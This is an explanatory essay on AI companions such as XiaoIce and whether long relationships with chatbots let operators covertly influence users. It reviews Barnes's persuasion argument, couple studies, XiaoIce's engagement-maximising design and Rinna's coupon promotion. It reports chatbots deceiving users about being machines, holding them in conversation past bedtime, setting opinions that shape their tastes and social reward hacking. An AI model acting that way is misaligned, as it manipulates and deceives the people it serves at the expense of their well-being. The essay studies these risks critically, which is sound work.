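# XiaoIce and AI companions: can long-term relationships with chatbots influence their users?

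## AI companions and the claim that they can influence their users

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. It answers as a fairly consistent character, and the conversation may continue for months or years. Companies sell some chatbots for this purpose, including Replika and Character.AI, which are well-known examples in English. XiaoIce is older than both. Microsoft launched it in China in 2014 and designed it to form lasting emotional bonds. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can also become companions when users begin confiding in them.

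Psychologists would call a user's bond with an AI companion parasocial, meaning that the other side does not return it as a person would. The word comes from research on television audiences, who can feel that they know a presenter who has never heard of them. A companion is a less typical case because it answers, and it may remember what the user wrote last week. The company that operates it can also change what it says. The claim is therefore that a long relationship with a companion gives the operator, or whoever pays or pressures the operator, a way to change what the user believes, buys or does.

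### Who uses them

Estimates for American adults range from a few per cent to more than a third, and much of the spread seems to come from how pollsters word the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which has the narrowest measure, reports that 4% of US adults said in February 2026 that they ever use a chatbot for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30 in the same survey, the shares were 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 12% of teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

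In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked a looser question, whether people had ever used "AI companion apps". In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% said yes, but only 8% called themselves frequent users. The same month, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey from Elon University in North Carolina, counted 27% of internet-using adults as companion users. Its very wide definition covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66% of the group had ticked. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all online adults. These figures are much closer to Pew's.

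Older numbers come largely from the companies. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites Character.AI's statement that it received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search. It also mentions a Reddit forum about AI companions with more than 2.3 million members. These figures don't measure how many people have a lasting relationship with a chatbot.

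A study or law that covers only products marketed as AI companions would miss most people who use chatbots for companionship, because most of them use general assistants. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. The list of answers left out Replika, so the survey may undercount specialist apps a little. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report from a workshop that Stanford ran with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". A Virginia state report, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), likewise treats general assistants, therapy bots and companion apps together.

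### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

In the simplest case, a companion recommends a song because the user has praised similar songs and will probably like this one. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's belief or choice by talking to them, openly or not. Persuasion is not wrong in itself, and it is part of what makes a friend interesting.

Now suppose a record label has paid the operator to promote the song. The companion's message is identical, and the user may even enjoy the music, but the user does not know who wanted the song recommended or why. This is covert influence, meaning influence whose existence, aim or sponsor the person does not notice. If the companion mentioned the payment, the message would be an advertisement.

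In another version, no record label is paying. The user declines to listen to the song, and the companion answers that it will be hurt if they don't. This is manipulation, which exploits a weakness or an emotion instead of giving reasons the person could weigh, because the companion's supposed hurt has no bearing on whether the song is any good. The pressure here is overt, and covert influence doesn't have to involve emotional pressure, so evidence that an app does one is not evidence that it does the other. A companion could do both at once if a label paid for the recommendation and the companion also said it would be hurt.

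*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, which resembles the paid song, a user asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner, and it names a restaurant that pays for chatbot "airtime". In the second, the partner asks the user about a candidates' debate and then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. The paper defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not its designers intended that. A companion trained to prolong conversations might come to recommend whatever songs kept people talking, even if no sponsor had paid for them and no one had planned it.

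### Barnes's argument

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is an early and unusually explicit argument for taking AI companions seriously as a means of influence. Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk.

Barnes concedes that short messages from strangers persuade people very little. Political canvassing in the United States appears to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and Barnes thinks more would have switched if brief exposure to the right message could change minds. Some studies of propaganda found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of vote share, though often from very little exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week.

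The next premise is that friends and partners probably persuade people a good deal more. Barnes admits that data on this are hard to get. If it is true, personal time is the scarce input in persuasion. No campaign has enough people to give every voter an amusing friend who talks to them each evening for a year.

An AI companion can spend those evenings with a user at very little cost. An assistant, a tutor, a therapist or a brand's persona might do the same. For the premise to hold, the AI only has to be around as much as a close friend is, and doesn't have to argue better than a person.

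The remaining premise is that an operator can set a companion's opinions, whereas a human friend forms their own. Barnes cites XiaoIce, which was modified in 2017 after it made remarks critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and whose Japanese version was reportedly successful at promoting products. Together, the premises imply that companions could have something like the influence one spouse has on another, and that a company could sell this influence, or a state could commandeer it, on a large scale. Barnes expected plenty of buyers, given that firms spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. Training data would also be affordable, because at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions.

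Barnes proposed a test for what she calls a companion bot. The bot has a persona built for one particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. It passes if there is about an even chance that, after some months, the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to keep talking to it, and that its effect on their opinions is like that of "a partner who's fairly charismatic and opinionated". The bot's opinions must also be fully controllable.

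She estimated a 30% chance that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce such a bot at least a year before the arrival of AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning. After that point, she thought, persuasion would matter less by itself. The estimate does not cover whether a company would use the bot to manipulate anyone. She gave the same 30% to an assistant that people trust to filter their news, and 15% to a more capable avatar that could become a stranger's most trusted source after as much conversation as the stranger wanted. "These are very made-up numbers", she wrote. She also guessed that the whole problem was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard worry about AI systems whose goals differ from their makers' goals.

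### Objections

Barnes raises several objections herself, including an evolutionary one. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy tricks left that work on people in general. She notes that deliberate attempts at extreme persuasion, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success, though she suspects that the programme was badly run. It is less clear how much the evolutionary objection applies to companions. It applies best to short encounters with people one has no reason to trust, whereas a companion has months to build trust. A companion's influence also doesn't need to be permanent, because on Barnes's account it is enough that the person keeps coming back for advice before the last effect has worn off.

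The canvassing results have the same limit. They measure the effect of a few minutes of conversation at the door, which people who argue that companions influence users already accept is small. They cannot show that a year of evening conversations with a chatbot has a larger effect.

Training a chatbot to persuade people is difficult in practice because what they say they believe just after a conversation is easy to collect but a poor guide to what they will believe or do next month. A bot trained on such answers might become good at getting people to say they agree and little else. Commercial training may even make bots less persuasive. Barnes expects systems that learn from customer feedback to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce the views they already hold. It would be hard to use such a companion to change users' minds, at least on subjects they care about. It might still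 influence their choice of songs, restaurants and minor candidates, about which they have no existing view.

One reader replied under the post that even the companion-bot test was more extreme than anything likely within five years, and that cheaper censorship and better propaganda would do serious damage without any chatbot friends. Five years later, chatbots can converse fluently and tirelessly, as Barnes expected, and people do form bonds with them. The half of the test about opinions is harder to settle, partly because it needs a benchmark for how much an opinionated partner changes anyone's views.

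### How far partners and friends change each other's views

Couples tend to agree about politics, which may be because partners influence each other or because people choose partners who agree with them. Researchers have to follow couples over time to separate these explanations. *Intimate Partners' Political Influence* (Fluit, Overall and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,613 couples in New Zealand from ten annual waves of a national survey, from 2013 to 2022. Each year both partners rated six political parties from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

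Their statistical model first estimates each person's usual level of support for a party. It then tests whether, when one partner's support is above or below that level, the other's tends to shift the same way a year later. This held for all six parties, and each partner's support predicted the other's. When one partner's support rose a point above its usual level, the other's rose by 0.06 to 0.27 points the next year. A couple would not notice changes this small in everyday life, but they count as medium to large effects for this kind of model because it has already removed everything stable about the couple. Fluit and colleagues found no influence on the general scale from liberal to conservative.

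That null result fits with *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* (Miculka and Imhoff, 2026), which followed two smaller samples of couples and measured broad outlooks such as authoritarianism and readiness to believe in conspiracies. Partners resembled each other substantially but did not grow more alike, which suggests that they were already similar when they met.

Neither study is an experiment. In the New Zealand study, an event that affected one partner a year before the other could produce the same pattern even if neither partner influenced the other. The couples had also been together for 25 years on average, so they may have done most of their converging long before the survey began.

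New relationships, such as those between college roommates, might show larger effects. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* describes a survey of more than 1,600 first-year students at two American universities, 24% of whom changed their ideological position over the year. Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views* adds that among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters did not change at all, but of those who did, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate. Some of that movement would happen anyway, since a student at either end of the scale can only move inwards, and so towards anyone who differs.

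A weaker version of Barnes's second premise holds. People close to us can probably shift which party we favour by a little each year, but there is not much sign that they remake our general outlook. A companion only as persuasive as a human partner would therefore have less effect than the phrase "charismatic and opinionated" suggests. Companions would matter because an operator could tilt millions of them the same way at once, whereas human partners influence each other in different directions, and much of that influence must cancel out across a country. The operator's ability to do this follows from Barnes's premise about control, and studies of couples cannot test it.

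### Preferences that shift inside the relationship

Kirk and colleagues think that in a long relationship, an AI companion affects what its user wants. It also affects how the user judges its behaviour, and developers use those judgements to correct it. The argument so far has instead treated the user as someone with settled views that an outsider tries to change. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, usually make a similar assumption for convenience, that a person's wants are stable and exist before the person uses the system. Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning a system while taking account of how it and its user influence each other.

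After a year of a companion's song recommendations, a user might come to love a kind of music they used to ignore. Friends often influence each other this way, and we usually call it a benefit of having friends. Asking the user whether they are happy with the result doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate, because the companion helped form the taste they are judging by. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is still hard in practice to tell legitimate change from undue influence.

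They also describe "social reward hacking", a harm that could arise without anyone intending it. A system uses social cues to get more of what its training rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is a familiar example.

Kirk and colleagues argue that the bond depends on the user perceiving a relationship, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. Three things strengthen that perception: each side's behaviour affects the other, the partner seems irreplaceable, and past conversations carry over into new ones. Memory and personalisation supply all three. Kirk and colleagues also cite studies showing that people take advice more readily from other people they feel close to, and suggest that single-conversation experiments may underestimate the influence of a long relationship. Their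 paper is theoretical and has no new data, and the analogy between human friends and chatbots still has to be tested.

### Five steps from attachment to covert influence

For a relationship with a companion to become a channel of covert influence, five things must hold:

1. The user becomes attached to the companion.
2. The attachment raises the user's trust in it, what they disclose to it, or their reliance on it. (Reliance here means wanting to take problems to the AI and acting on its advice.)
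3. Someone steers what the companion says.
4. The user's beliefs or behaviour change as a result.
5. The user does not notice the influence, its aim or its sponsor.

Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. A user may be devoted to a companion but ignore its music recommendations, or rely on it heavily when its operator has no interest in steering users.

Surveys are best at measuring the early steps. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that, in the Elon survey, 36% of companion users felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool and 31% considered their AI a friend. It also reports that 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in its information and advice, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. These answers show that attachment and trust occur in the same population, but not that one causes the other,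 since people also trust search engines and calculators without feeling attached to them.

The answers about later steps are harder to interpret. Of the same users, 27% said their bot sometimes wants to keep them talking, but this impression isn't evidence of what its operator intends. Eleven percent had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for, but the survey had no question about whether anyone's vote changed. A questionnaire is little help with the fifth step, because people cannot report an influence they didn't notice. To study such influence, a researcher has to know what the companion was steering users towards and compare them with people whose companion was not steering them that way.

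## How Microsoft built XiaoIce to keep people talking

Microsoft designed XiaoIce to keep users coming back and talking at length. Four Microsoft employees who built it state this goal in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) and explain how the system chose its replies. An earlier version of the paper, by the same four people, has the same title (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). The figures in both versions come from Microsoft's own records.

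Within 72 hours of XiaoIce's launch on 29 May 2014, users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. Microsoft's staff have translated the name both as "Little Ice" and as "little Bing", after the search engine it was built on. By July 2018 it ran on more than 40 platforms in five countries, including WeChat and Weibo in China, and in Japan it was called Rinna. XiaoIce came before the large language models behind current chatbots and, unlike them, worked mostly by finding an old reply that suited the new message.

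### An 18-year-old girl

The team gave XiaoIce a fixed personality because they thought users would come to trust a chatbot that stayed in character. On WeChat she was an 18-year-old girl, reliable, sympathetic, affectionate, funny, and knowledgeable without showing off. She is instead 17 in *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Nautilus, 2016), by Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group responsible for XiaoIce, and 19 in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018).

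To choose the character, the team collected conversations from millions of people and marked each person as having a "desired" persona or not. People whose messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests did not qualify. Most of the people who qualified were young women, so the team made XiaoIce a young woman. But Zhou and colleagues don't say how many users overall were young women, so we can't tell whether young women were more likely than other users to qualify. Even if they were, it wouldn't follow that people grow more attached to a young woman than to, say, a middle-aged man.

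A chatbot needs some engineering to stay in character. Because it learns from dialogue written by many different people, it may give its age as 16 in one reply and 18 in the next. XiaoIce always answers 18. In one example, a user asks whether it was also 18 last year, and it replies that it had wished to stay 18 forever and the wish came true.

### Conversation-turns per session

The team's main measure of success was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a conversation. Wang defines a turn as one alternation between the two parties. If a user has three conversations with XiaoIce in a week, of 4, 10 and 40 turns, the CPS is 18. The 40-turn conversation accounts for most of this figure. CPS does not depend on how often the user comes back, so someone who had a single 18-turn chat in a year would have the same CPS.

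A high CPS is a bad sign for most software that people talk to. Shum and colleagues expected one turn for a web search, one to three for an assistant such as Siri, and three to seven for a system that handles customer service or travel planning, but ten or more for a social chatbot. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. The system has the answer but replies with something else to draw the user out. It gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

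The XiaoIce team averaged CPS over millions of users and usually over one to six months, because making a chatbot worse can raise its CPS in the short term. Other researchers had found that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" sometimes lengthens a conversation because the user has to explain, but few people want to talk to such a bot again. A useful feature such as a weather forecast may satisfy the user in one turn and lower that day's average, even if it gives them a reason to return.

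This makes the measure harder to game, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem. People who give up on the chatbot have no later sessions to count, so the average can stay high while they leave. The team also tracked the number of active users, but the paper defines these as people who had subscribed, so those who had stopped talking to XiaoIce could still be counted.

### Picking a skill, then a reply

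To reply to a message, XiaoIce's top-level policy first picks a skill, a component for one kind of conversation, and the skill then picks the reply. The team released 230 skills in about five years. Ordinary text goes to Core Chat, the skill for open-ended talk. A photograph goes to a skill that comments on images, and a picture of food can prompt a reply about its calories. A very unhappy message can start a skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days", which has run in more than 50 million conversations.

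Zhou and colleagues describe all this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices. At each turn the system observes a state s, made up of the conversation so far and what the system has inferred about the user. It then takes an action a = π(s), where the policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The user's response supplies a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward, which here means the highest expected CPS, since the reward is continued conversation.

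The mathematics describes the team's goal better than it describes the software. Simple keywords trigger some skills, and engineers wrote the dialogue rules for most of them by hand. The team worked by trial and error, rather than using a single algorithm to find the policy with the highest CPS. They ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions of the system and comparing the results. They concede that the value of a unified mathematical framework for building such a system "remains to be proved".

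Core Chat has a topic manager that changes the subject when there are signs that XiaoIce has run out of things to say or that the user is getting bored, such as the replies "OK", "I see" or "go on". It picks a new topic that is related to the conversation, fresh, popular, likely to interest this user, and of a kind that users have accepted before. In a one-month A/B test, the topic manager raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5.

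Shum and colleagues also explain how to steer a conversation towards chosen topics. At every turn the system favours candidate replies that are closer to those topics, so the subject shifts gradually. They intended this for "positive" topics, but the method would work for any topics the operator chose.

### How the system produces one reply

Before XiaoIce answers a message, it rewrites the message to make sense on its own by identifying names, replacing pronouns and completing fragments. In one conversation that the team published, a user remarks that XiaoIce seems to like Ashin, the lead singer of the band Mayday, a lot. When the user later writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the system changes "him" to "Ashin". When XiaoIce offers him the song *The Time Machine* and he answers only "Okay", the system adds "send *The Time Machine*".

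Classifiers then label the message with one of 11 intents, such as greeting or requesting, one of five emotions, and the user's opinion of the topic (positive, negative or neutral). If the system recognises the account, it adds a stored profile of the user. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting list the query empathy vector, e_Q.

From this list, some hand-written rules and XiaoIce's own fixed profile, the system draws up a second list, which describes the reply it is looking for. This is the response empathy vector, e_R. For the remark about Ashin, the two lists look like this:

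| | The user | XiaoIce's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | music, Ashin | music, Ashin |
| Intent | request | inform |
| Mood | sad and nervous, then neutral | happy |
| Opinion of the topic | neutral | positive |
| Age and gender | 25, male | 18, female |
| Occupation | salesman | AI chatbot |
| Interests | singing, music | music, games, films, singing |
| Personality | quiet, serious | reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

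XiaoIce's opinion of Ashin is therefore an entry in a list, and the engineers wrote the rules that fill it in. The user has no strong feelings about the singer, but the rules require a reply with a positive opinion. Barnes's premise that an operator can set a companion's opinions was literally true of XiaoIce, at least on subjects like this.

The system next gathers possible replies. It searches a database of messages and replies for messages similar to the user's and retrieves up to 400 of the replies to them. The team collected this database from the internet and from XiaoIce's own chats, and by 2018, 70% of what XiaoIce wrote came from its own past conversations. A second search, through sentences from public lectures and news reports, helps with less common subjects and can add up to 400 more. To widen this search, the system looks up related topics, so a question about Beijing also brings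 in the Great Wall at Badaling and Beijing snacks.

A neural network writes up to 20 more candidates. It combines the two lists into one vector,

v = σ(W_Qᵀ e_Q + W_Rᵀ e_R),

where W_Q and W_R are weights learned from past dialogues and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1. The network uses v at every word it writes, so the reply depends on who is asking as well as on the question. When researchers trained a similar model on scripts from American sitcoms, its answer to "Do you love me?" included the name of the character who had asked.

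Finally, a ranking model scores each candidate on how well it fits the latest message, the conversation as a whole, and the mood and opinion in e_R. For replies from the database of past exchanges, the score also depends on how closely the old message resembles the new one. The system picks at random from the candidates that score above a threshold. If it has no valid candidate, it uses a line an editor wrote in advance, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" The team avoided "I don't know", which gives the user nothing to answer. The reply to the remark about Ashin was "Why not? You don't like him?"

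### What counted as a good reply

Microsoft trained the ranking model to recognise good replies using 50,000 hand-labelled dialogues. A reply scored 0 if it was irrelevant or showed no empathy, and so was likely to end the conversation. It scored 1 if it was acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going. To score 2, it had to show empathy, suit XiaoIce's character and delight the user, which made it likely to "drive the conversation".

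Zhou and colleagues give the example of the message "I have a pain in my stomach". Replying that exercise is good for your health scores 0, "Have you been drinking hot water?" scores 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. The hot water question at least concerns the pain, while the top-scoring reply offers more time with XiaoIce as the remedy. That reply may well be kinder, and distraction helps with some pain, but replies earned no credit for finding out whether something was seriously wrong.

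In one example that does not fit this pattern, the user says "I did not pass the exam". Encouragement to try again scores 1, and a joke that at least the user can stop wondering about the result scores 2. The higher-scoring reply is simply funnier. The scale combines empathy, charm and the length of the conversation in one number, so the scores a model learns from do not show whether a reply did well because it helped the user or because it kept them talking.

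The team rated comments on images automatically, by how often users had followed them up, instead of using human labels. The data consisted of 28 million images with six comments each. This part of the system therefore defined a good comment as one that kept the conversation going. For a photo of a friend pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a comment that named the tower scored 1, and one that offered to help hold it up scored 2. In an A/B test, the image skill doubled the expected CPS (conversation-turns per session) of conversations that contained images.

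### The Ashin conversation

The full conversation about Ashin begins with the user's nerves about a singing competition, which his company has entered him in as lead singer. XiaoIce asks whether his singing has improved, tells him not everyone can be a lead singer, and mentions that its own idol is one too. He asks who that is but shows little interest in the answer, and XiaoIce tells him he wouldn't understand anyway. He complains of boredom, then says he is only being cute. XiaoIce offers a hug and suggests a good sleep would help him relax, and he says he is going to bed.

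XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, and adds that it is going to see its idol in its dreams. This brings the singer back into the conversation, and the user responds by remarking on how much XiaoIce likes Ashin. XiaoIce says it loves all his songs, especially *The Time Machine*. The user has never heard it, so XiaoIce offers to send it, and he accepts. He finds the song touching and saves it to his favourites. XiaoIce tells him it chose the song specially for him. When he asks about upcoming concerts, XiaoIce offers to remind him to buy tickets as soon as one is announced, and he agrees.

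The user had written ten messages by the time he said he was going to bed, and he wrote nine more afterwards. Zhou and colleagues cite the exchange as a success for the topic manager, which found a related topic when the user was "about to terminate the conversation". XiaoIce had suggested sleep itself, but when he agreed, it tried to keep him talking. In another transcript from the paper, a user says good night in the first message and the conversation still runs to more than thirty exchanges.

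The team adds that XiaoIce learned the user's preferences from this conversation, including "the singer he loves". But a few minutes earlier, he had said that he neither liked nor disliked the singer, Ashin. XiaoIce had introduced Ashin, praised him and supplied the song, and it could then use the user's new preference to choose what to talk about next time. This is a small example of the preferences that Kirk and colleagues describe as forming inside the relationship. Nothing in the paper suggests that anybody paid for the recommendation, and the user seems to have enjoyed the song. We don't know whether he would have stayed up chatting without it, because the team chose the conversation as an illustration and didn't compare it with anything.

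### From 5 turns to 23

Average CPS rose from 5 to 23 over six generations of XiaoIce, according to Zhou and colleagues:

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

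Most of the increase came between the second and third generations, when the team added images and voice. The most elaborate parts of the system came after CPS had stopped rising. The neural network that writes replies arrived with the fifth generation, and the full empathy module, which labels the user's mood and plans the mood of the reply, arrived with the sixth. Wang gave a figure of 23 in January 2016, when the third generation was current, so CPS may have levelled off earlier than the table suggests. The team argues that the empathy module kept CPS at 23 while they were adding skills that shorten conversations, such as controlling the lights at home. That is possible, but CPS could also have stayed flat if the module had no effect.

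In an A/B test of the empathy module on the social network Weibo, conversation turns per session (CPS) did not change significantly. The team considers the module a success because active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. This is weak evidence because subscribing takes much less commitment than talking. Publicity could also have produced the rise, and the team does not report how many users Weibo would have brought in over those three months without the module.

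Even the total number of users depends on how they are counted. In January 2018, Shum and colleagues reported that XiaoIce had "more than 100 million unique users", while the table above lists 500 million active users for that time. The difference may be because people subscribed on several platforms, or because many subscribers never wrote a message.

The team also compares XiaoIce's 23 turns with the 9 it found for conversations between humans in its own user study. The paper does not describe who took part or what they talked about. Even if the figure is right, longer conversations don't necessarily mean a closer relationship. Two people who live together may exchange a dozen short messages about dinner, while a bored stranger may tease a chatbot for half an hour. CPS shows that people were willing to spend time with XiaoIce, but it doesn't measure whether they trusted it, confided in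 it or took its advice.

### One user over two months

As evidence that users form relationships with XiaoIce, Zhou and colleagues present extracts from one man's conversations with it over about nine weeks. In the first, he tries out its functions. Within two weeks he is discussing a Japanese comic. By the fourth week XiaoIce has given him a nickname, and he is asking it what kind of boys girls like. After seven weeks he talks to it almost every day, and when he remarks on how quickly it always answers, it replies that it would do anything for him. He says he has never had such a feeling before. Two weeks later, in their 71st session, he tells XiaoIce that a woman has just turned him down. It answers that somebody turned it down today as well, and assures him that he is clever and handsome.

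The extracts are believable, and something like this probably happened to many users. But the people who built XiaoIce picked this man out of hundreds of millions of accounts. They do not report how many others lost interest after the first session, or how many talked for months and still thought of XiaoIce as a toy. The team inferred the stages of the relationship, from curiosity to friendship to companionship, from his messages, apparently without asking him. The extracts also do not show whether he took XiaoIce's advice. Finding out how common such attachment is would require following a random sample of new users from the day they started.

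In the first session, XiaoIce also avoids telling the man that it is a chatbot. When he asks whether it is human, it replies that he will find out if he chats with it more. When he asks if it isn't an AI chatbot, it answers "So what?" and promises not to be cold to him. These replies fit poorly with a principle that Zhou and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper, that developers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. Wang reports that many early users took about ten minutes to realise they were talking to one.

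### The team's ethical worries

Privacy is the first ethical concern that Zhou and colleagues discuss. XiaoIce learns about users' moods, friends, colleagues and opinions on sensitive subjects, and the team thinks users should control who gets access to this information. They point out that a man who has missed a promotion might complain to his friends, but not to his co-workers or telemarketers.

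The XiaoIce team also worries about addiction. No human being has XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, and people who get used to it might come to expect the impossible from others. The team proposes making it clear that XiaoIce is a machine and cannot replace human company, and using it to bring people together, for instance in group chats. This is a sensible aim, but the team did not judge its work by whether users saw more of their friends.

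The XiaoIce team says the user should be in control unless the system detects that users may harm themselves or others. They ask whether this exception should cover someone who isolates herself by talking only to XiaoIce. If a user starts a long conversation at two in the morning, XiaoIce can suggest going to bed and continuing the next day. The team also limited each session to 30 minutes to force breaks "for the sake of the user's health".

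Zhou and colleagues mention the limit in the same passage as XiaoIce's record conversations, which they present as evidence that they were achieving their goal of long-term relationships. The longest, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about four a minute. The team checked that the user was a person, not a bot. Either this conversation took place before the limit existed, or the user could start again after a short break. Zhou and colleagues do not report how long the breaks were or whether they reduced anyone's use.

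The XiaoIce paper does not discuss influence on users' opinions at any length. It comes closest when it cites Apple's guidelines for its assistant Siri, one of which is that an artificial being should not impose its values or opinions on a human. The paper does not explain how this would apply to a chatbot that expresses opinions, as XiaoIce does when it says it loves every song by Ashin.

### Is optimising for engagement already influence?

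In a narrow sense, XiaoIce's design clearly influenced its users. The team changed the system, measured how much longer people talked as a result, and kept what worked. Most users presumably did not know that raters had scored replies by whether they would prolong a conversation. If influence is covert when people do not notice its aim, this was probably covert influence, though only over how they spent their time. The measured effects of single changes range widely, from half a turn for the topic manager to a doubling for images.

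Novelists and good hosts also try to hold people's attention, and we don't usually accuse them of manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, proposes judging influence by whose interests it serves. On this view, developers who make engagement the goal have put influence ahead of the user's interests before the first conversation. That seems too quick a verdict on XiaoIce, because a person's interests and their engagement can coincide for a long time. The team averaged engagement over months to try to reward features that users would still value later, and it added useful skills that shortened conversations.

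CPS doesn't distinguish conversations that are good for users from those that aren't. A user who talks to XiaoIce until dawn because she can't bear to stop raises the average as much as one who is having a wonderful time. If the system is rewarded for keeping the first user talking, the result may be what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking, even though nobody intended it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered psychological dependence. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces a range of emotional harms to training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction over long-term well-being.

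Such harm is difficult to detect from the conversations alone. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what counts as social reward hacking, and that users may be reluctant to discuss it or unable to judge it objectively. The Ashin conversation could be read as a pleasant chat about music or as a successful effort to stop somebody going to bed, and it was arguably both.

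XiaoIce's developers decided which changes to test and which to keep, but later researchers trained chatbots directly to increase the number of turns in a conversation. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites the XiaoIce paper to justify using the number of turns as a reward. In a conversation of N turns, the utterance at position n earns γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and ten turns, the first utterance earns about 3.9 and the ninth earns 9. The chatbot therefore gets more credit for what it said in longer conversations, especially near the end. The same researchers also rewarded laughter, which made the bots extremely supportive and cheerful. This suggests that a simple reward can change a chatbot's whole manner.

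In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues applied the idea to Chai, a commercial platform. They trained a model on signals from user interactions to predict which replies would engage people, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The method resembles XiaoIce's ranking model, except that it learns from users' behaviour instead of human ratings.

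These results are about keeping people talking, and none of them shows that a chatbot changed what anybody believed or bought. But XiaoIce already had most of what an operator would need to attempt this: a profile of each user, opinions that its developers could set, a way of leading conversations towards chosen topics, and constant data on how people responded. To use these to sell something, an operator would mostly have needed to choose a different goal. In Japan, Microsoft had already connected Rinna to a grocery store's coupons.

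## Coupons, censorship and changes of owner: who controls what XiaoIce says

Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, sometimes offered users a shop's coupon in the middle of a chat. In a conversation that Shum and colleagues published, a user writes that they are very hungry, and Rinna suggests cookies. When the user can't decide what kind to have, Rinna names a crisp cookie as its favourite. The user wants to try one, and Rinna mentions the coconut flavour, then tells them to type "please give me a coupon", which they do.

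Shum and colleagues explain that Rinna held the coupon back until the user's intention was specific and clear. But Rinna made the intention specific. The user was only hungry at first, and a rice ball would have dealt with that just as well. Rinna also had no way to taste the cookies. In this exchange, Rinna resembles Burtell and Woodside's hypothetical virtual partner, which recommends a restaurant for pay, but here the coupon makes the shop's involvement fairly obvious, though only at the end, when the user already wants the cookie.

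### A higher conversion rate than advertising

According to Shum and colleagues, Rinna achieved "a much higher conversion rate" for the shop than coupon markets or advertising campaigns in Japan, meaning that a larger share of the people who received an offer went on to buy. Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in almost the same words. This is the closest either paper comes to evidence that XiaoIce changed what people bought, but neither gives the rate, the rates it was compared with, the number of coupons or the name of the shop.

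Rinna could have achieved a higher conversion rate without persuading anybody. Suppose a shop sends a cookie coupon to 1,000 people, 50 of them want a cookie, and 10 of those 50 use the coupon. The conversion rate is 1%. Now suppose Rinna finds the same 50 people by chatting, sends the coupon only to them, and again 10 use it. The rate is 20%, but the shop has sold the same number of cookies. In the published conversation, the user had to type a request for the coupon, which few people would do unless they were thinking of using it.

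Neither paper reports a control group for measuring persuasion. Microsoft could have randomly chosen half of the users who mentioned being hungry to receive the recommendation and the coupon, while XiaoIce chatted with the other half about something else. The shop could then have compared what the two groups bought.

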